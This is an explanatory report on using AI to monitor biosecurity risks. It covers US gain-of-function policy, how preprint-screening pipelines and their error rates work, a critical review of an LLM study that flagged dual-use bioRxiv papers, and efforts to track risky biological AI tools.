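# Automated biosecurity monitoring: using AI to scan research, track biological tools and test models for risk

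## What is monitored, and why automate it

Automated biosecurity monitoring is the use of AI systems to look for signs that biological research, or software built for it, could help someone cause serious harm. Targets include scientific papers, AI models that design proteins or genomes, chatbots, orders for synthetic DNA, and governments' declarations about their own laboratories. Experts still do most of this monitoring by hand, and all of it takes place before an outbreak. Disease surveillance, which looks for infections in clinics, sewage or animals, is a separate field that this report does not cover.

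The main reason to automate monitoring is that there is too much material for the few people qualified to judge it. Biologists post tens of thousands of preprints (papers made public before peer review) every year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), cites a count of over a thousand AI tools for biology, and companies release new language models every few weeks. Few people can judge this material because telling a worrying virology paper from an ordinary one requires knowing the virus. At half an hour per paper, one such expert would need 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years, to assess 10,000 papers.

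### The basic terms

**Biosecurity** is the protection of dangerous biological agents, and of materials and information related to them, against theft, misuse and deliberate release. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words. Published papers are a biosecurity matter only because the definition includes information. Physical biosecurity measures include locking a laboratory freezer and logging who opens it. Biosafety concerns accidents, and its measures include gloves and air filters.

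**Dual-use research of concern (DURC)** is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, quotes the long-standing official wording, which covers work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences". For example, vaccine makers need to know which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, but research that measures this also shows where immunity is weak. Most biology could conceivably be misused, but the term covers only the small part where the misuse would be both direct and grave.

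A **pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP)** is one that alteration has made more transmissible or more harmful and that could start a pandemic. The weakened flu virus in a nasal-spray vaccine is also altered, but it is not a PEPP because the alterations make it milder.

A **biological AI tool** is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A **language model** reads and writes text. The distinction between them is becoming less clear. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system in which language models plan gene-editing experiments and design the molecules for them. Junior researchers have used it to edit genes successfully. Testing the language model alone would give a poor idea of what such a combination can do.

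### Oversight by hand

Without automation, oversight starts inside the institution, where committees of scientists and safety staff review proposed laboratory work. In the United States, the rules for these reviews date back nearly fifty years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, proposed replacing them in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft would extend biosafety review to all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk experiments.

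Funders add their own conditions, usually a signed statement about a project's risks before they release any money. Journals see the work only after it is done, and their part is mostly voluntary. The 2026 US policy merely suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for worrying manuscripts. Every few years an expert panel also publishes a report on which kinds of experiment deserve attention, and these reports remain influential for many years. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky pathogen research, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the categories in the 2026 policy already appeared in the Fink Report of 2004.

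Nearly all of this depends on researchers describing their own work correctly. If a scientist overlooks or ignores a risk, the work can reach publication without an outsider checking the proposal for risks.

### US policy in late 2026

US oversight no longer uses DURC and PEPP as its working categories. According to Reason (2025), the Obama administration paused some work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a review framework followed in 2017. A May 2024 policy put DURC and PEPP under one set of rules. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement. The White House missed its first deadline, and the replacement came out on July 20, 2026. Scientists and AI developers still use both older terms because most of the literature uses them.

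The new central category is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. To fall under it, a project must involve a biological agent, must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and must be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". In plain words, the outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
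- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent.

Federal money may not support DGOF research. Work that only has the potential for one of these outcomes may still receive money after a longer review. A person or a committee carries out each check. The lead researcher attests in writing to what the project is. If it may qualify, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution first analyze its risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and a single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declared that their work was not of this kind.

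Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law-firm analysis, identifies the move from lists of pathogens to judgements of risk as the policy's most important conceptual change. Institutions must now evaluate all their life-science research, whatever organism it involves. Before this policy existed, Pannu and colleagues argued for a similar move in the testing of AI models. They grant that lists set clear boundaries, are easy to follow and still help control access to whole organisms. But they object that a list cannot anticipate new technology and may make people less watchful about whatever it omits.

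A computer can easily check a paper for the names of listed pathogens. Deciding whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of changing a virus's host range requires understanding the experiment, which keyword software cannot do and a language model perhaps can. But the model needs a standard to apply, and the standard is in dispute. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the summary from the federal health-preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that scientists disagree and that even some who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate matters.

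The policy mostly exempts purely computational work. It covers a proposal to build an organism that a computer designed, but not the design work itself, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern takes part. For the exempt work, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a proposal in *Nature* by the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey to go further and make DURC policies themselves reflect the risks from AI.

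The procedures for applying these rules are unfinished. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potential DGOF projects on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. The policy gives two different deadlines for such guidance, 120 days in one section (November 17, 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the expected implementation date. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the projects as paused and showed no NIH guidance on the policy.

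### How a monitor works

Monitoring systems track very different things, but almost all follow the same six steps. A system that screens preprints is a useful example.

1. **Collect.** Software downloads every new preprint from a public server. This is easy to automate when the source is open. Unpublished work never enters the system.
2. **Filter.** A cheap test removes what is plainly irrelevant, such as a survey of alpine flowers. Keywords or a small model will do. A worrying paper that the filter drops is gone for good, because the later steps work only on what remains.
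3. **Score.** An automated grader, which is a language model that scores documents or answers against written criteria, rates each remaining paper. The criteria and their point values form the rubric. One of them might be whether the authors changed the range of hosts that a virus infects. Until recently this step needed an expert.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** The threshold is the score at or above which the system raises a flag. The comparison is trivial for a computer. Choosing the number is a human decision about which errors people prefer to live with.
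5. **Pass to a person.** Software can sort the queue and mark the passages behind a high score, and the reviewer then makes the judgement. A flag means that an item needs attention; it is not a finding of danger or wrongdoing.
6. **Act.** The reviewer may write to the authors, alert a funder or close the case. Some actions are open to automation, and a few need it: a chatbot's reply has to be blocked within seconds or not at all, which leaves no time for a committee.

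### Counting the errors

Four numbers measure how well such a system performs. Suppose it scans 100 papers, and experts who later read all of them agree that 10 are concerning.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of all items that are concerning, here 10 of 100, or 10%. **Recall** is the share of concerning items that the monitor flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are concerning, 8 of 17, or about 47%.

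Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the operators raise the threshold, the system might flag only 5 of the 10 concerning papers and 2 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 5 in 7, about 71%, but the system misses half of the concerning papers. A developer can therefore report an impressive figure for either measure while the other is poor. In practice, concerning items are also far rarer than the one in ten assumed here, which sharply lowers precision.

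The table's percentages depend on experts agreeing on what "concerning" means, and the US definition is in dispute. Two careful reviewers could fill in the rows differently, which would change every percentage.

### Information, capability and harm

People disagree about this partly because they treat three questions as one: whether dangerous information is present, whether a system has a dangerous capability, and whether harm is likely. Each question needs different evidence.

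An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. A monitor can look for it directly in a text, but finding it does not show how much difference it makes. The gain in a person's ability that comes from using an AI system is called uplift. In a classroom exercise at MIT that Chan and colleagues describe, chatbots took under an hour to identify candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to acquire them. But when OpenAI compared 100 participants with and without GPT-4, all of them with internet access, GPT-4 improved accuracy on tasks related to biological threats at most mildly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current systems, but it shows why uplift has to be measured against what people could already find.

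Capability means what a system can do, or enable a user to do, and it varies with the task. Chan and colleagues report a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. In a randomised study of 153 people, by contrast, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks in a real laboratory, though they made modest gains on intermediate steps. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the studies measured different things. They also cite a later analysis that disputes the reassuring reading of the laboratory result and argues that people overstate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is.

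Checking what information a model was trained on can even give the wrong idea of what it can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the finished model further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, which a check of the original training data alone would not have revealed.

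Harm is the hardest to establish, because it depends on who uses a system and on their intent, skills, materials and safeguards. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. This is a striking capability, but a virus that infects bacteria is very different from one that spreads between people. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed. Pannu and colleagues propose that evaluators start with capabilities that could lead to pandemics. They argue that agents that do not spread are self-limiting, however dangerous they are to those exposed.

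The effect of a capability also depends on who has it. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone amateur gains information and help with troubleshooting but still struggles with the physical work, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment. An insider may bypass the safeguards altogether. A state programme gains less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, though a small gain there could have larger consequences. A score for a paper or a model doesn't measure these differences, so estimating likely harm from it requires separate evidence about the people and their means.

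## Screening scientific papers for dual-use content

Scientific papers are the easiest material for a monitor to collect, because preprint servers let anyone download titles and abstracts in bulk. Checking papers before they go online is still mostly manual. At bioRxiv (2022), the main preprint server for biology, staff first confirm that a submission is complete and reports new research, while software checks it for plagiarism. A volunteer who leads a laboratory then considers whether the work is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. Such harm covers far more than dual-use research. The server's example is a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer. The process usually takes one or two days, and about 5% of submissions fail, for all reasons combined.

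*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find dual-use content in such papers. The authors call it the first systematic analysis of its kind. The paper is itself a preprint, and they describe the work as ongoing.

### How the bioRxiv study worked

The abstract reports a screening of 52,000 preprints, but the language model scored only 1,000 of them. A keyword search removed most of the rest, and the authors set aside 1,361 papers that had passed the search.

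| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts from 2024 and 2025 | 52,713 |
| Contained a listed term | 2,361 (4.5%) |
| Most recent of these, which GPT-4.1 scored | 1,000 |
| Received a flag | 232 |

The search terms came from the 2024 US policy on DURC and PEPP and from the control list of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export rules for weapons-related materials. The authors say the terms included technical protocols and policy phrases, but the list in their appendix contains only the names of pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons. A paper about an unlisted virus may therefore never reach the language model, whatever the researchers did to the virus. The search can also miss papers that use another name for a listed agent. For example, the list has "Monkeypox virus" but not "mpox", the current name of the disease.

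The starting collection may also omit papers that no journal accepted, which have had the least outside review. The appendix links to a bioRxiv data feed for preprints that journals later published, and if the collection came only from that feed, it left those papers out.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored each paper's title and abstract on 17 criteria, using whole numbers from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence). Nine criteria cover DURC, such as making a pathogen more virulent or changing which hosts it infects, and three cover PEPP. The authors devised the other five, which they call governance criteria, to catch practical detail such as exact doses or production methods. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time because order can influence a model's answers. The authors averaged the three scores for each criterion and flagged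 any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one.

Of the 232 flagged papers, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a PEPP criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. Thirteen reached it in all three groups. The most common DURC flags were for altered host range (3.5% of the 1,000 papers) and for changes in the tissues a pathogen infects (3.1%). Because the authors took the most recent papers rather than a random sample, the flag rate may differ among the 1,361 they set aside. If the rate were the same, the full collection would produce about 548 flagged papers, or 1% of it.

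### What earns a flag

The threshold for flagging a paper is fairly low. A score of 3 requires only partial direct evidence or clear evidence from context, such as the choice of an animal model. An abstract can reach the threshold without reporting that anyone altered a pathogen.

A worked example in the prompts pushes the scores further in that direction. It uses a study of how H5N1 bird flu strains from humans, cattle and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The study gets a 3 on the PEPP criterion for deliberate enhancement of a pathogen, and the stated reason is that differences in transmission imply a potential for adaptation. The study's title describes a comparison of strains and mentions no enhancement. Public-health scientists make such comparisons to learn which strain deserves the most attention.

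Another PEPP criterion requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a COVID-19 vaccine trial might meet it. Of the 142 papers with PEPP flags, 86 did not reach the threshold on any DURC criterion, and many of those may have been flagged only because of their subject. The 142 figure is not a count of papers about PEPPs, because a pathogen is a PEPP only if someone has altered it.

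Sharma and colleagues also tried their method on a study by Gracias and colleagues of how a bat coronavirus enters and multiplies in bat and human cells. The method flagged the study for host range, tissue infection and pandemic potential, although Sharma and colleagues call the study's purpose legitimate. Measuring what a natural virus can do may produce an information hazard. Such flags are therefore defensible if the monitor is meant to map sensitive knowledge, but they are probably false alarms if it is meant to find experiments that escaped proper review.

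### Agreement between runs

To see how consistently a model scored the same paper, Sharma and colleagues used **Krippendorff's alpha**, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. On an ordered scale, a disagreement between 0 and 5 counts more than one between 2 and 3. Klaus Krippendorff recommends a value of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for exploratory ones.

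Suppose two runs each flag 10 of 1,000 papers, and only 5 papers appear in both sets. The runs disagree on 10 papers, or 1%. By chance they would disagree on roughly 2% (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). Alpha is then about 0.5, even though the runs agree on 99% of the papers. The low value is justified because half of the papers flagged in each run are not flagged in the other.

For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. The authors count eight criteria at or above the exploratory level, one of which, at 0.668, qualifies only after rounding. Alpha was lowest for two governance criteria, routes to obtaining an agent (0.332) and details relevant to weapons (0.395). The authors also ran GPT-OSS 120B, a model that anyone can download, on the same 1,000 papers. Their summary reports ten criteria at the exploratory level for this model, but only five of the individual values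 reach it.

It is also unclear which criteria some of the values describe. The reliability table and the appendix use the same labels, D1 to D9, with different names:

| Label | Name in the appendix | Name in the reliability table | Alpha, GPT-4.1 | Alpha, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Enhanced virulence | Enhanced harm potential | 0.797 | 0.519 |
| D2 | Disrupted countermeasures | Disruption of immunity | 0.644 | 0.693 |
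| D3 | Treatment resistance | Antimicrobial resistance | 0.664 | 0.827 |
| D4 | Altered host range | Enhanced transmissibility | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| D5 | Aerosol transmission | Enhanced virulence | 0.613 | 0.619 |
| D6 | Altered tissue tropism | Immune evasion | 0.758 | 0.657 |
| D7 | Environmental persistence | Novel platform | 0.721 | 0.544 |
| D8 | Weaponisation | Scaled production | 0.531 | 0.248 |
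| D9 | Novel properties | Weaponization | 0.668 | 0.659 |

Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, but immune evasion and tissue tropism (which tissues a pathogen infects) are different properties. "Enhanced virulence" is D1 in one list and D5 in the other. If the reliability table uses names from an earlier version of the rubric, the values may still be correct, but readers can't tell from the table whether 0.752 measures the consistency of judgements about host range or about transmissibility.

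Even a perfect alpha would not show that the scores are correct, because all three runs used the same model and instructions. If the instructions lead the model to treat a comparison of strains as enhancement, it will probably do so in every run. Averaging the runs reduces random variation but does not remove errors they share.

### The missing answer key

Testing accuracy requires papers for which the right answer is already known. Sharma and colleagues had no large set of expert judgements, so they used two control groups: 500 bioRxiv papers that the word search had rejected, and 500 random papers from arXiv, a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Averaged over all 17 criteria, the rejected bioRxiv papers scored 0.020 and the arXiv papers 0.001, compared with GPT-4.1's average of 1.162 for the 1,000 papers that had passed the search.

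The authors then compared each group with random scoring, in which every number from 0 to 5 is equally likely and the average is 2.5. All the groups scored significantly lower. A screener that always answered zero would also pass this test, even though it would miss every dangerous paper.

The order of the groups is better evidence, since a screener that always answered zero could not produce it. It shows that scores rise when a paper concerns a dangerous agent. But the word search had already separated the papers on that basis, and a program that gave a point for each listed pathogen would rank the groups in much the same way. The controls do not test whether the system can distinguish worrying research on a dangerous virus from harmless research on the same virus, which is the harder task and the reason the system needs a language model.

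The two models also gave the same papers very different scores. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.162, while GPT-OSS averaged 0.19. Without expert answers, we cannot know which model was more accurate. Part of the gap may come from how the authors calculated the averages. According to the appendix, most of GPT-4.1's scores were zero and few reached 1, which would put its average well below 1.162. The authors may have averaged only the scores above zero, because the prompts told the model to leave zeros out, but they do not say so.

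*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compared models with experts on 24 papers about microbes and cancer, also found that some models were stricter than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all 24 papers relevant, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano rated 13 only "somewhat relevant". GPT-5 Nano identified the important findings but gave the lower rating when a paper lacked direct proof of cause. In dual-use screening, two models could similarly understand a paper equally well and still place it on opposite sides of a threshold. Anyone who replaces the model in a screening system therefore has to choose the threshold again.

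Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the lack of large-scale human validation and describe their scores as "algorithmic consensus, not definitive risk judgments". They name three other limits:

- They did not read full texts, supplements or code, which usually contain the most sensitive detail.
- A flag shows that information is available, and leaves open whether anyone could or would misuse it.
- The US and Australia Group lists and the English-only bioRxiv sample may not represent other literature.

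The lack of full texts matters most for the governance criteria, because scientists usually put production methods and exact conditions in the body of a paper. The authors plan to read full texts and to compare the model's scores with expert judgements. The experts will also need to read unflagged papers, because with flagged papers alone they can measure precision but not recall.

*Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications* (Ting, Caswell and colleagues, 2019) reports an older and much smaller experiment that did have expert labels, for 272 abstracts. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, trained simple programs that judge a text by how often each word occurs, and tested them on abstracts held back from training. The best programs found about 90% of the abstracts of at least potential concern, and their better versions had a false-alarm rate below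 30%.

The team also had a list of words the expert associated with dual-use research, such as "enhance", "modify" and "virulence". In a poster on the project, also titled *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*, Caswell, Ting and colleagues reported that these words were not the strongest indicators. The surrounding words were needed both to find concerning papers and to avoid false alarms. This is a reason to doubt any system that starts with a word search, although the expert's words mostly described techniques and effects, whereas the bioRxiv list names agents. Because there were so few abstracts, the programs may also have learned one expert's habits. Ting and colleagues wanted tests on larger and more varied collections before drawing wider conclusions.

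### Evidence from medical reviews

Medicine has far more screening data with known answers. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug relieves a symptom. Reviewers search databases, read hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts, and keep the few that meet written criteria. Researchers can later give the same records to a language model and compare its decisions with the reviewers'. Like preprint screening, this task involves short texts, written criteria and few items that qualify.

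Some screening results are very good. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes using GPT-4o to screen papers for a review of treatments for anhedonia, a loss of the ability to feel pleasure. The researchers refined their prompts on 1,045 records and tested them on 11,939 others and on two later updates. The model kept every study the human reviewers finally included, and in simulations it cut the screening work by 65% to 85%. Its recall ranged from 58% to 100% against the reviewers' first decisions, which they based on titles and abstracts alone. The reviewers rejected every paper the model missed by this stricter measure when they read the full text.

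Other models and topics gave less consistent results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of at least 90%. Qwen 2.5's recall fell as low as 77% on one review, though it saved the most work. Small numbers of eligible studies make the highest recall figures less certain than they look. One review had only 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records, and a screener with a true recall of 86% would still find all 20 about one time in twenty.

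*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) collects results from many earlier tests. The table gives a few of them, with the published specificity converted into a false-alarm rate:

| Model and test | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first review | 90.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4, first review | 80.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, second review | 95.8% | 88.4% |
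| GPT-4, second review | 87.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4, six clinical reviews | 76% | 9% |

In the two reviews that allow a direct comparison, the older GPT-3.5 found more of the relevant papers but also wrongly flagged many more irrelevant ones, and in the second review it flagged nearly every paper.

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* measured the trade-off between recall and time saved by testing 515 prompts with three models on four reviews. The prompts with the highest recall found 98.8% of the relevant papers but also flagged 91.3% of the irrelevant ones, and would save just over a week on a typical 67-week project. The prompts with the best balance of precision and recall would save more than eight weeks but miss over a quarter of the relevant papers. An operator screening for dangerous research would probably want high recall, which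 in this test left people with nearly all of the reading.

Further training on examples may ease the problem. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) argue that results so far have been inconsistent because instructions alone may give a model too little context. They trained a small model for one review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. The training raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 81%. The Sandia team, by comparison, had only 272 labelled abstracts on dual-use research.

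### Why medical accuracy may not carry over

Many of the models in these tests are at least one generation old, and current ones probably read abstracts better, but that would not remove the main differences between the two tasks.

Medical criteria refer to things that abstracts usually state, such as the treatment, patients and trial design. Abstracts rarely state that their findings would help an attacker, so a screener has to infer this from the experiment and from what other papers have already revealed, because a result that adds nothing new gives little extra help.

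Experts may also read a whole paper and still disagree about whether it is dual-use research of concern, whereas in a medical review, reading the full text settles most disagreements about whether a study qualifies. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* attributes the problem partly to who assesses the research and when. Many surveys have found that few scientists are aware of the destructive potential of their work, so the small number of known cases may partly reflect a failure to notice others. The article also notes that people regard research differently before and after a controversy, such as the one over a 2001 paper on an altered mousepox virus. A model trained on past expert decisions would learn these blind spots along with the expertise.

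Medical review teams also adapt their instructions to one narrow question and check them against known answers, whereas a preprint monitor would have to apply one rubric to all of biology, from crop diseases to protein design. A medical review can often still be sound if it misses one study among dozens, but a paper missed by the monitor could be the only dangerous one that year. Clinical researchers generally want reviewers to find their trials, while a scientist who expects objections can describe the work in bland terms.

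For these reasons, medical reviews are evidence that a language model can apply a clear standard to an abstract, but weaker evidence that it can recognise danger.

### The machine cost of a year's preprints

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it charged $2 per million tokens of input and $8 per million tokens of output. The estimate below uses those prices and a round figure of 50,000 preprints a year.

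Sharma and colleagues used three prompts, one for each group of criteria, and ran each three times. This makes nine requests per paper if the prompts go to the model separately. Judging by the printed prompts, the instructions take roughly 1,000 tokens per request. A title and abstract add about 350, and a short reply might take 150.

- Input: 9 × 1,350 = 12,150 tokens, which cost 2.4 cents.
- Output: 9 × 150 = 1,350 tokens, which cost 1.1 cents.
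- Total: about 3.5 cents per paper.

For full texts, the calculation replaces the abstract with a paper of 10,000 tokens and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Material | Papers | Cost per paper | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that pass the word search (4.5%) | 2,250 | $0.035 | about $80 |
| All abstracts | 50,000 | $0.035 | about $1,750 |
| All full texts | 50,000 | $0.21 | about $10,400 |

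Screening every full text with a model ten times as expensive would cost roughly $104,000 a year, still a modest sum for a national agency. These figures exclude the software, its maintenance and the reviewers' time, which would probably cost far more.

For abstracts, the word search saves less than $1,700 a year in model fees, and it is the step most likely to miss a worrying paper about an unlisted agent. A better reason to keep it is that, without it, the model would read far more harmless papers and could flag some of them by mistake.

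### Who screens papers now

Journals have used software for part of this screening for years. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes 16 journals, including the *Journal of Virology*. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASM combines an automatic search for keywords and listed agents with questions that people answer about each manuscript. Flagged papers go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board. At the time of the case study, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with editorials.

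Springer Nature comes closest to screening manuscripts for dual-use content with AI. *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025), its January 2025 announcement, says the publisher was testing software on more than 100 journals to alert editors to unsuitable manuscripts. Another Springer Nature page, *Harnessing AI to power research integrity*, lists "misuse threats" among the 14 matters the tool helps editors check and says a human expert takes part at every step. The announcement establishes that the check exists but does not show that it works. Manusights' *Journals Are Using AI Submission Screening*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks to authors, compares public documentation from three publishers as of July 2026. Only Springer Nature's list mentions misuse. The guide gives no detection rates and notes that a publisher's tools may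 not be active at every journal.

*One Study, Two Paths* describes an older survey in which only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that only a minority of journals had such policies even in 2021. It also describes the most famous disputes, over work on the 1918 flu virus, bird flu and horsepox, in which editors and advisers ultimately favoured publication. But Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows editors to decline a paper whose risk of misuse outweighs its benefits, and authors are expected to disclose when regulations apply to their work.

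Preprint servers have done less in public. The automated checks that bioRxiv described in 2022 were for plagiarism and duplicate publication, and Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2026 that its dual-use policy had not changed meaningfully since the rise of generative AI. Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv, has said that dual-use screening "already happens to an extent", according to *Biosecurity dual use screening project proposal*, a forum post seeking support for such work. Servers now also have to screen for formulaic, possibly AI-written manuscripts. Sever estimated that bioRxiv and its medical counterpart turn away more than ten of these a day, according to infoDOCKET's *AI content is tainting preprints* (2025), which relays a report in *Nature*. Greene, a co-author of the ASM case study, has argued in online comments that preprint servers can overcome the difficulty of screening large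 numbers of papers, citing ASM as an example.

Funders still appear to rely on human reviewers, as the US policy of July 2026 does. Under that policy, reviewers see a project before the work begins, when a warning can still change an experiment.

### Proposed uses

Sharma and colleagues would rather add safeguards to open science than restrict it. Three of their proposals do not depend on the screener. Authors could declare dual-use content by ticking boxes when they upload a preprint. Journals could publish abstracts openly but limit detailed methods to researchers who verify their identity, as some human genetic databases already do. Grant applicants could include a short assessment of their project's risks.

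A fourth proposal would use screening software to sort cases for institutional biosafety committees, so that experts could read high-scoring submissions first. This would catch concerns earlier than scanning published preprints, and the committee could consider the full research proposal. The bioRxiv results do not show how well the software would sort such proposals, because the model processed only titles and abstracts. Sorting would also be less risky than filtering, as long as the committee still read the low-scoring cases. Otherwise, it could miss any case that the software wrongly scored low.

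The authors also want to use the screener to remove dual-use papers from the training data of scientific language models. They cite O'Brien and colleagues, who found that such filtering could keep hazardous knowledge out of a model while preserving its general abilities, and that it made the knowledge harder to restore through further training. A filtered model can still use harmful information supplied in a prompt.

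False alarms would matter less here than in a system that contacts authors. Removing 1% of bioRxiv papers by mistake would probably do little harm to a general-purpose model and would not involve accusing anyone. The harm could be greater for a model meant to help virologists, because the removed papers would come disproportionately from their field. Missed papers remain a problem for both kinds of model, and a filter that checks only abstracts could let through a paper whose sensitive content is all in its methods section.

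## Tracking new AI tools for biology

Many of the papers a preprint screener scans also introduce new software. A paper with no dangerous findings can still come with a free program that predicts which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies. Another kind of monitor therefore tracks which biological AI tools exist, what they can do and who can obtain them.

Watching a handful of companies and using computing power as a guide can help governments monitor language models, but these methods do not work well for biological AI tools, according to *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. A fairly large number of research groups in several jurisdictions build these tools. How well computing power predicts their risk is also an open question, though it strongly predicts what a chatbot can do.

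The best figures come from *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. The report covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. A few developers reported how much computing they used. The smallest amounts equal about a day on a single graphics chip, and even the largest biology-specific projects used about a hundredth of what a leading language model needs. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits the field more than a shortage of computing power.

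Cheap development also weakens the usual controls. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) points out that restrictions on chip exports often do not affect such tools, and that nobody can recall a tool after an open release. Few developers build in their own safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of leading language models but in only 1.4% (about 17) of the other models.

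### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created the Global Risk Index to find the tools that matter most for misuse. They divided the field into eight categories:

- viral vector design (altered viruses that carry genes into cells, mostly for gene therapy)
- protein engineering (new or improved proteins, such as antibodies and enzymes)
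- small biomolecule design (mainly drug-like molecules)
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction (for example, how transmissible or drug-resistant a microbe is)
- host–pathogen interaction prediction (for example, whether a virus can enter a certain type of cell)
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation.

The team then searched for tools in every category and narrowed the list in two steps. Zakaria gives the numbers for the search, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the final ratings.

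| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| From a literature search | 890 |
| From experts' suggestions | 196 |
| From a targeted search | 45 |
| All unique tools | 1,131 |
| Shortlist of tools with potentially leading capabilities | 367 |
| Individual assessment | 57 |
| Red: the team recommends action | 13 |
| Amber: needs case-by-case follow-up | 15 |
| No immediate action | 29 |

Several of the Red tools can, for example, predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Over 60% of the 13 Red tools (at least eight) are open source. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a weekend hackathon project, reports that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action.

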